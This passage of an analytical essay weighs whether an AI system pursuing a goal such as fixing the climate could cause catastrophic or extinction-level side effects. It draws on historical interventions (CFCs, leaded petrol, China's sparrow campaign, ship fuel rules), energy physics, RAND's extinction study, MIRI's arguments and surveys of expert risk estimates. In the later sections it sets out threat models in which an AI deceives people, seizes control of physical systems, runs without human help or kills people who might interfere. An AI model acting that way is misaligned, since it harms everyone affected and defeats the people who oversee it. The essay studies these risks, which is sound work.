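Agents also do worse when their environment complicates the task. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added four complications to tasks in a simulated set of apps. In one, somebody other than the user asked for a change to the task. In another, an action failed without the agent learning whether it had taken effect. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent when all four were present. A system working on the climate would certainly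 hear from people who disagreed about what it should do, and it often wouldn't know at once whether an action had worked. However, some of the complications in the study were deliberate attacks, and failing a task is not the same as harming someone.

The small number of tests also limits what the results can show. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 40 scenarios, but Li and colleagues calculate that this is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 8.8 per cent. Failures at that rate would be a nuisance in office work. Ruling out much rarer failures would take far more trials, as it does in drug testing, and the trials would have to resemble the real task.

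## What past large-scale interventions show

People have already changed the atmosphere several times, usually while trying to solve another problem. These cases give some idea of how large plans go wrong and how long people take to notice and stop them.

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, gives five reasons why deliberate actions often have results nobody expected. People may not know enough to predict what will happen, and finding out takes time they would rather spend on something else. They may wrongly assume that a method that worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they ignore any others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may commit them to an action regardless of the consequences. A public prediction can also change what people do.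 Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer encouraged them to form unions, which helped to prove it wrong.

Ignorance and error would be smaller problems for an AI system that knew far more than people. But giving it a fixed proxy objective would build in something very like what Merton called immediacy of interest, where people want the intended result of an action so much that they ignore its other effects.

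### A refrigerant that hardly reacted with anything

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safer replacement. CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic, and hardly react with anything. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam as well. No one considered their effect on the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

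CFCs rarely react with other substances, which made them safe to use in a kitchen. It also kept them from breaking down in the lower atmosphere, as more reactive gases do, so they lasted long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, more than 40 years after CFCs went on sale.

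Nobody predicted where chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer most. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded similarly low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC production.

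The ozone layer is still recovering. The US weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) reported that unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reported that the previous year's hole was among the weakest since 1992. Someone who looked at either year alone could easily misjudge whether the Montreal Protocol was working.

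CFCs are the historical case that best fits the argument about AI, because a harmless aim led to worldwide damage that nobody had listed as a risk. The damage could have been much worse. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Bromine is almost a hundred times as destructive to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom, and the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen argued that if industry had chosen bromine compounds instead, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists understood the cause.

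### Harms that experts had pointed out

In 1921 Midgley had already found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Lead was known to be poisonous. In 1924 several workers died at a Standard Oil plant. According to NDTV's *Leaded petrol use eradicated globally, will prevent 1.2 million premature deaths*, staff had nicknamed one building there the "looney gas building". Doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. In 1926 an American government committee found no good grounds for a ban but wanted more research, and the industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades.

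Until the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead. The United States then began to phase it out, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce smog. Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol, ran out in July 2021. *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (Smithsonian magazine, 2021) notes that some 117 countries were still using it less than 20 years earlier. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. The delay occurred mostly because drivers and oil companies benefited at once, while the harm was thinly spread and hard to trace to any one cause, and had little to do with unknown side effects.

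China's campaign against sparrows did its damage much faster. In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain, and Mao added the birds to a list of four pests that China was to eliminate within seven years. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the biologist Zhu Xi objected because sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70 to 80 per cent of the diet of young birds. Zhu pointed out that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead anyway. In 1958 and 1959 people killed about two billion sparrows by destroying nests, shooting the birds with slingshots, and banging pots so that they could not land and died of exhaustion.

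A famine in China killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. Forced collectivisation and the state's seizure of grain were major causes, so for a long time people could only guess how much the campaign to kill sparrows had contributed. Frank and colleagues estimated how suitable each county's environment was for sparrows, then compared harvests before and after the campaign. Suitability made no difference to harvests before the campaign, but afterwards rice yields fell by a further 5.3 per cent and wheat yields by a further 8.7 per cent for each standard deviation of extra suitability. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in the same counties. Frank and colleagues calculate that killing the sparrows caused 19.6 per cent of the national fall in crop yields and nearly two million deaths.

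Smaller harvests only partly explain those deaths. The state also demanded more grain from the counties that had lost most, apparently because officials expected places without sparrows to produce more. They did this before checking whether killing the sparrows had increased harvests.

The national totals are less certain than the comparison between counties, since they depend on what would have happened if China had kept its sparrows. That comparison may understate the damage, because locusts fly from one county to the next. Frank and colleagues tested many other explanations, including steel production and the loss of farm animals, and the effect remained.

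Scientists protested again once insects had spread, and this time Mao listened. In the spring of 1960, bedbugs replaced sparrows on the list. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, and rice and wheat yields gradually recovered.

### Cleaner ship fuel and a warmer planet

On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, lowered the limit on sulphur in ship fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent to protect people's lungs and hearts. Ships now emit about 8 million tonnes less sulphur dioxide a year, a cut of roughly 80 per cent. Sofiev, Winebrake and colleagues (2018), in *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs*, predicted that the rule would cut premature deaths from ship pollution by 34 per cent, to about 250,000 a year, which implies about 130,000 fewer deaths annually.

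Researchers knew beforehand that removing sulphur from ship fuel would also remove some cooling. Sulphur from ships forms tiny particles on which cloud droplets grow. With more particles, the same amount of water forms more and smaller droplets, and the cloud reflects more sunlight.

Scientists still disagree about how much warming the fuel rule caused. They express the effect as extra heating per square metre, averaged over the Earth. Jordan and Henry, in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, estimated 0.139 watts, and most recent models give about 0.1. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air accounts for about 2.3 watts.

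Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* that these models agree because they share a mistake. The models assume that sulphate particles are fairly large when they leave the ship, but measurements of exhaust show that most are very small. With realistic sizes, the same mass of sulphur makes between 10 and 79 times as many particles, and the estimate rises to between 0.19 and 0.31 watts. If more of the sulphur also leaves the ship as particles, the estimate reaches 0.41 watts.

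Measurements of actual clouds suggest otherwise. The University of Utah's *Cleaner ship fuel changed clouds, but not their climate balance* (2026) describes a comparison of clouds near the Azores in the two years before and after the rule. Afterward, there were about 15 per cent fewer particles for droplets to form on, and the droplets were fewer and larger, as expected. But the clouds also held more water, and they reflected as much sunlight as before. The comparison covered only one stretch of the Atlantic, so it doesn't rule out warming elsewhere.

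Almost seven years after the change, estimates of its effect still differ by a factor of four, even though it could hardly have been easier to study. The change was sudden and worldwide, its date is known, and satellites were collecting data at the time. If an AI system planned an intervention in an ocean, the effects would probably be even harder to measure.

### Cooling the Earth on purpose

The fuel rule also gives a small preview of what could happen if geoengineering, a proposed solution to climate change, were stopped suddenly. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024) called the rule's effect an "inadvertent geoengineering termination shock". According to Live Science's *Cutting pollution from the shipping industry accidentally increased global warming, study suggests*, they thought it could at least double the rate of warming in the 2020s. Other scientists, quoted by the Science Media Centre,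 replied that the study's estimate of 0.2 watts of extra heating per square metre covered only the oceans, so the figure for the whole Earth would be about 0.1, and that the study might have counted some of the warming twice.

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, for instance by brightening clouds or spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Volcanic eruptions show that sulphur dioxide can have this effect. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put about 15 million tonnes of the gas into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by roughly half a degree for about a year.

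An AI system scored only on global temperature would have good reason to choose spraying sulphate particles, because it is fast and far cheaper than removing 1.2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. Rainfall might also shift, and the particles can help chlorine destroy ozone. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the UN's latest ozone review, now covers the effects of such spraying.

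Stopping the spraying could also be dangerous. Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.2 degrees a decade, and spraying cancels all of that warming for 50 years. By the end, the spraying is offsetting a full degree. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. If the spraying suddenly stopped, most of that degree of warming could occur within a decade or two, giving people, crops and wildlife far less time to adapt.

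Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that such a shock is less likely than many people assume. The cooling would fade over months, which would leave time to resume, and several countries could keep spare equipment. Anyone who wanted to end the programme could reduce it gradually over decades. Their argument is persuasive, but less so if a war or an economic collapse leaves nobody able to run the equipment.

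An off switch is normally the last safeguard on an AI system. If the system ran the spraying and people discovered something else wrong with it, they could not safely turn it off until they had taken over its work.

### A disaster that physicists ruled out

In at least one case, people ruled out a worldwide disaster before they acted. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that an atomic explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Edward Teller had raised the possibility during the Manhattan Project and taken it to colleagues, including the fusion expert Hans Bethe, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on the physics, says calculations at Los Alamos ruled out the theory, contrary to a popular story that the question was still open when the first test went ahead. Some unease evidently remained,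 because James Conant briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when he watched the test in July 1945.

In 1946 three of the project's scientists, including Teller, wrote up the calculation, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary. A reaction can spread only if the hot region gains energy faster than it loses it. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would supply energy, and fast-moving electrons would radiate it away through the transparent air. The scientists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that practically every collision would cause fusion. They also assumed that all the energy would stay where it was released. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered.

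At around 100 billion degrees, energy losses were only about 1.6 times energy gains, though that is far hotter than any bomb then planned could make a large enough volume of air. Electrons also pass energy to light, which widened the gap. The three scientists still called further work "highly desirable". In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory ruled out a runaway reaction in the oceans as well. Even if seawater contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

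The scientists could do the calculation because somebody had thought of the danger, because it required comparing two quantities, and because nitrogen nuclei behave the same way everywhere. Where they were unsure of a number, they could use the most dangerous value and still reach a reassuring answer.

No comparable calculation was available for the sparrow campaign. The number of locusts depends on the weather, other predators, what farmers plant and how the insects breed. How many people starve then depends on what officials do with the harvest. Someone who assumed the worst at every step could predict famine from almost any change in farming, and so would reject nearly every change. As Merton observed, people also respond to predictions, which can change the outcome.

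Calculations in physics can go wrong too. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about six megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it reacted, and the yield reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew the general lesson in 2010, in *Probing the Improbable*. A calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full risk has two parts:

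risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster when it is flawed is one in a thousand, then the possibility of a flaw adds a one-in-a-million risk. The real risk is therefore about a thousand times the calculated one. The same correction would apply to an AI system's own estimate that its plan was safe.

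### How far survival is reassuring

Humanity survived these interventions, and people corrected most of the damage. China reversed its policy on sparrows after two years. Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after the first warning. Countries stopped using leaded petrol after almost a century. These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they are an unfair sample of large-scale interventions. The campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980 changed the world on a similar scale. Its best-known side effect is that people born since vaccination stopped have less protection against mpox, a related and usually much milder disease.

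Survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, however, because nobody would be here to record a failure. If people on each of 1,000 planets tried something with a 50% chance of killing everyone on their planet, about 500 planets would have survivors, and historians there would find a perfect record. If the chance were 1%, historians on about 990 planets would find the same record. They could not easily tell from that record whether the risk had been high or low.

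This problem doesn't hide smaller disasters, because plenty of people would survive to record them. If large interventions often came close to killing everyone, the record should include some that killed a tenth or a third of humanity. None of these cases did. Even the highest estimate of deaths in the Chinese famine, from all its causes, is about 1.5 per cent of the world's population at the time. This is good evidence against dangers that vary widely in scale, but much weaker evidence against a danger like igniting the atmosphere, where the fire would either spread everywhere or die out.

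Another reason for caution is that an AI system would not share all the physical needs of human planners. The executives who sold CFCs lived under the same ozone layer as their customers, so once they accepted the evidence, they had a personal reason to want a solution. An AI system would not have that reason, because it would not need the ozone layer. But shared needs were never a very reliable safeguard among people either. The leaders who ordered the killing of the sparrows were not the ones who starved, and the state kept taking grain from villages that had too little.

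An AI system might also do better than these planners. For leaded petrol, sparrows and ship fuel, experts had described the harm beforehand. A system that had read their work and given it proper weight would not have had the sparrows killed. But Mao had been warned too, and whether a system gave such warnings any weight would depend on its objective.

Speed and reach are harder to offset. CFCs built up over decades, which gave Molina and Rowland time to work out the chemistry while most of the ozone was still there. An AI system that could build factories and spread a new chemical in two years would leave much less time to discover the harm, unless it monitored the effects equally fast and stopped when they looked bad. The sparrow campaign moved that quickly, but only in one country, so China could restock with sparrows from the Soviet Union. Restocking would be impossible if a system made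 the same mistake everywhere at once.

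## Whether a side effect could reach everyone

Step 7 of the argument holds only if the harm from a plan reaches everyone, including people who live far from where the harm began and people who saw it coming. A plan that went wrong on every continent could kill billions of people and still leave survivors.

### Harm, collapse, loss of control and extinction

Public debate often treats very different disasters as if they were the same. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three permanent outcomes from disasters that societies can recover from:

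| Outcome | What has happened | Who is left |
|---|---|---|
| Severe but recoverable harm | Many people die or institutions fail, but societies can rebuild | Usually most of humanity |
| Irreversible collapse | Humanity has lost for good the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation | Some people |
| Permanent disempowerment | People have lost all real influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to regain it | Possibly everyone, in comfort |
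| Extinction | The last human being has died | Nobody |

The death toll does not determine which outcome has occurred. Ten billion people could be healthy and prosperous but permanently disempowered. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be the worst in history, but the roughly 80 million survivors might rebuild.

A claim that a side effect could cause human extinction needs its own argument, because people live all over the planet, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and can adapt. Evidence that an AI system could bring down the world's banks and power grids is weak evidence that it could kill a family of herders in Mongolia. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it. A claim that a collapse would be permanent needs separate evidence. A society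 that has not recovered after a century may need longer, so anyone making that claim has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

Sienicki and Sienicki express part of this as a formula:

chance of a permanent outcome through catastrophe = chance of catastrophe × (1 − chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once it happens)

The formula comes without numbers. If, for illustration, a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening and humanity had a 95 per cent chance of avoiding permanent harm afterwards, the chance of permanent harm would be 0.5 per cent. The formula leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another without a catastrophe ever occurring, so that risk has to be added separately.

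The chance that some people survive a side effect depends largely on how the harm spreads. A failed harvest or a poisoned river harms only some people, but a hotter climate affects everyone to some degree.

### Heat from energy use

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. Seen from space, it radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The Stefan–Boltzmann law, which relates a body's temperature to the energy it radiates, then gives the heat needed to warm it by 10 degrees:

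extra radiation per degree = 4σT³ = 4 × (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) × 255³ ≈ 3.76 watts per square metre

heat needed = 3.76 × 10 degrees × (5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres) ≈ 19,000 terawatts

Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, so this is roughly a thousand times present energy use. Growth of 3 per cent a year would take some 230 years to reach that level, while an industry that doubled its energy use every year would take only about ten.

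The estimate ignores feedbacks, the most important of which make warming worse. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Including feedbacks might cut the requirement to about a third, which would bring the date forward by less than two doublings, or about 37 years at 3 per cent growth.

Ten degrees of warming would probably not kill everyone. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that warming of 11 or 12 degrees would at times make the places where most people now live too hot to survive in without artificial cooling. People near the poles or high in the mountains could still go outside. But an industry that had reached 19,000 terawatts would add roughly another 10 degrees if it doubled once more.

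The system would need an enormous source of power other than the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Most of that sunlight turns into heat anyway, so solar panels add little heat. Even if panels covered all the world's land and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they would produce only about 5,500 terawatts. The rest of the power would have to come from nuclear reactors, fusion or sunlight collected in space.

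Waste heat threatens human survival only if machines can multiply very fast or people have lost the power to stop them. The most recent doubling of world energy use took roughly 40 years, and doubling it every year would require factories that build more factories with hardly any human labour. At 3 per cent growth, seven or eight generations would have time to notice the warming and object.

### Air, farmland and water

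Using up the oxygen would be harder still. In 1970 the geochemist Wallace Broecker calculated that burning all known reserves of fossil fuel would consume less than 3 per cent of it. An industrial process that locked up half the oxygen in the atmosphere as rust would need about 1,400 trillion tonnes of iron, or some 740,000 years of steel production at the present rate. If steel production doubled every year, this would take about 20 years, but the heat from the industry would probably become lethal long before then. Russell's catalyst avoids the need for industry on this scale only because it sets off a reaction that continues without further help.

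Farmland could run out much sooner. Solar panels covering an area equal to all the world's cropland would supply about 600 terawatts, some 30 times present energy use. Energy use would reach that level in five years if it doubled annually, or in about 115 years if it grew by 3 per cent a year. If the system built the panels on farmland, billions of people would starve before its waste heat made the planet noticeably hotter. It might well build on deserts first, since they are sunnier and mostly empty, but if its objective did not count food, it would have no reason to spare farmland after that.

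A shortage of land or water would still tend to leave survivors. If 5,000 people each needed half a hectare of farmland, they could live on 25 square kilometres, less than two-millionths of the world's cropland. Rain would also keep falling on remote islands where a system had nothing to build. The economic model in which a system cuts a survival good to zero treats that good as a single quantity, but farmland and fresh water are scattered across millions of places. To remove all of them, a system would have to build almost everywhere or pollute the rest.

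### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction, and they examined whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

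They looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause human extinction. Even if all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads exploded, the explosions would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs and could not contaminate all the farmland.

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Isolated communities would also close themselves off. RAND could neither show that disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

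The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer's team expected people to survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND considered this a true extinction threat, although it was unclear how AI would help cause it.

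The RAND team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human help. According to The Sociable, the report found extinction implausible in all three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". The argument about side effects involves no such intention, so it would fail at step 7 if RAND's conclusion applied to every possible route to extinction.

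RAND's argument that extinction would require intent is strong for weapons and disease, because somebody would have to track down the survivors. It is weaker for gases, which reach survivors without anyone looking for them. For gases, RAND argues that there would have to be intent because a project this large would have to be hidden from people who would otherwise stop it. Yet manufacturers made CFCs openly for decades, because nobody knew they were harmful.

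That history is unlikely to repeat with heat-trapping gases now, because scientists know what these gases do and measure them continuously. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues detected an unexpected rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of one CFC from air samples alone. RAND's scenario involves thousands of times as much gas, which people would almost certainly notice. The danger would therefore come from a substance whose effects nobody understood, or from a release that people noticed but could do nothing about.

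*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, focuses on the second possibility. It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to three methods, and that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI system that had taken control in a similar way could then take as long as it needed to do anything else.

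One commenter objected that this changes the question, since RAND had set out to study extinction. The Dutch example also has limits. The Netherlands faced an invading army as well as bombers, and it regained its freedom because other countries could still fight. But the Observatory is right that control matters more than the death toll. 230 years of warning is ample protection, but only for people who can still shut down factories.

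### Death as a by-product

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would kill people even if it did not want them dead. Soares summarized the argument in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He says that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so a system may end up with strange drives that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such drives would use the world's resources for its own ends, and "we die as a side effect".

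In *Its Favorite Things*, the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the objection that people might be useful to an AI by saying that they are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. Economists sometimes point out that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. The horses' survival then depended on whether people cared about them, not on how much work they could do.

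The comparison with horses also suggests a weakness in the argument. Some people liked horses and kept them. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly could keep a few thousand of them alive with very few resources, on a tiny share of the planet's land. Yudkowsky and Soares think even that much care is unlikely. Today's language models sometimes protect living things without being told to. This is a modest reason to think Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic, but a far more capable system may not behave the same way.

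MIRI lists three reasons why such a system would be lethal. It could use the materials and energy that people need to live. It could kill people because they might interfere or build a rival. Its construction projects could also make the Earth uninhabitable through waste and heat, possibly within a few months. Killing people because they are a threat is deliberate, even if the system bears them no ill will, so only the other two would kill people as a side effect.

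Heating the planet within months would require industry to grow extraordinarily fast. Warming just the top 100 metres of the sea by 10 degrees in three months would take about 190,000 terawatts, nearly 10,000 times present energy use. If the system also had only three months to build up to that level, it would have to double energy use about once a week.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can multiply faster than factories. Some microbes double within a day, so weekly doubling is physically possible. But microbes live on existing food, whereas an industry also has to find ore, build reactors and repair what breaks. MIRI accepts that a mind 10,000 times as fast as a human one could not develop technology that much faster, because experiments take time. People on land might die before the sea had warmed that much, and poisonous waste might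 act faster than heat, but nobody has shown that a few months would be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares's account supports the idea that an indifferent system could kill everyone, but not the idea that the trouble would begin with a badly worded request about carbon dioxide, like the one in Russell's climate example. MIRI distinguishes between choosing the wrong goal for a system and failing to give it the chosen goal, and considers the second problem more fundamental. It says developers are not even on track for a disaster of the "be careful what you wish for" kind, because they have no reliable way to give a system the goal they choose.

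Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* likewise describes a system that aims for the wrong state of the world as much more dangerous than one that only does accidental damage. This ranking is reasonable because a system that gains from damaging the sea has a reason to stop people from repairing it, which a system that damages it by mistake may not have.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

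The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15 per cent. Each respondent who was asked about extinction received one of three versions of the question:

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean | Answers |
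|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. The wording also affected the estimates. The median for a disaster caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for a disaster caused by AI in any way, even though the first is one kind of the second and so cannot be more likely. Naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

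Other surveys show that results depend heavily on who is asked and how. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median estimate for extinction was 2 per cent. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a version of the 2023 question to their audience, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend a talk about AI and extinction are more likely than most to be worried about it. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey with open questions, in which very few AI researchers raised the subject unprompted.

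Individual estimates vary even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio at 20 per cent and Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent, both for some kind of catastrophe. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't intervene. MIRI also quotes Hinton as once suggesting 10 per cent within 20 years and another time suggesting more than 50 per cent, with no date.

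In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, joined a public argument that began when a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, as quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the post for a blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. According to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger considered the risk from present models low but worried about systems that build more capable successors.

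### Why sceptics doubt the figures

Some sceptics doubt that dangerous systems are coming soon. In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argued that language models were improving more slowly than before, and that many researchers did not expect them to lead to human-level AI. The claim about pace is now out of date, and experts disagreed widely at the time about how far AI would get. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

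Vermeer's doubts are harder to dismiss, because they concern the number and resilience of people, not the limits of AI. Even a system that can prove theorems would have to affect people on every island to cause extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, other critics object that speculation about the far future draws attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. That may be a good reason to spend money differently, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

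People who build AI may also lack the expertise to judge this risk. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same resources. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21 per cent had heard of it, so the rest can't have weighed the argument. But people who study AI safety may have chosen the field because they were already worried, and neither group has special knowledge of how many people could survive in a much hotter world.

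### How much of the risk comes from side effects

None of these figures measures the risk from side effects alone. The 2023 questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, which might leave everyone alive, and cover every way AI could cause either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' worries into two broad groups: people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. A climate plan that poisoned the air could involve a loss of control, but it would fit neither group if people carried it out themselves in good faith.

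*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) has the same difficulty. It reports the answers of 241 language models to the first of the 2023 questions. Each model also had to pick the most likely cause from four categories: loss of control, competitive pressure, organisational failure and malicious use. Side effects could belong to any of the first three. The models' training data presumably also included many human estimates, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

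Estimating the risk from side effects alone requires further assumptions, and the result depends almost entirely on them. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent. If half of that is extinction, and a fifth of the extinction risk comes from side effects, the chance of extinction from side effects is 1 per cent. If only a tenth is extinction, and the side-effect share is still a fifth, the chance is 0.2 per cent. No large survey has collected the answers needed to choose between these figures.

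Forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 70 per cent. A forecaster who does well on such questions still has no record on extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

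The estimates are good evidence that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, but they help little in judging any particular route to extinction. Physical limits can sometimes narrow down the routes. For waste heat to warm the planet by 10 degrees within Hubinger's ten years, energy use would have to start doubling every year almost immediately. So anyone who expects extinction that soon must be assuming either much faster growth in energy use or a cause other than heat.
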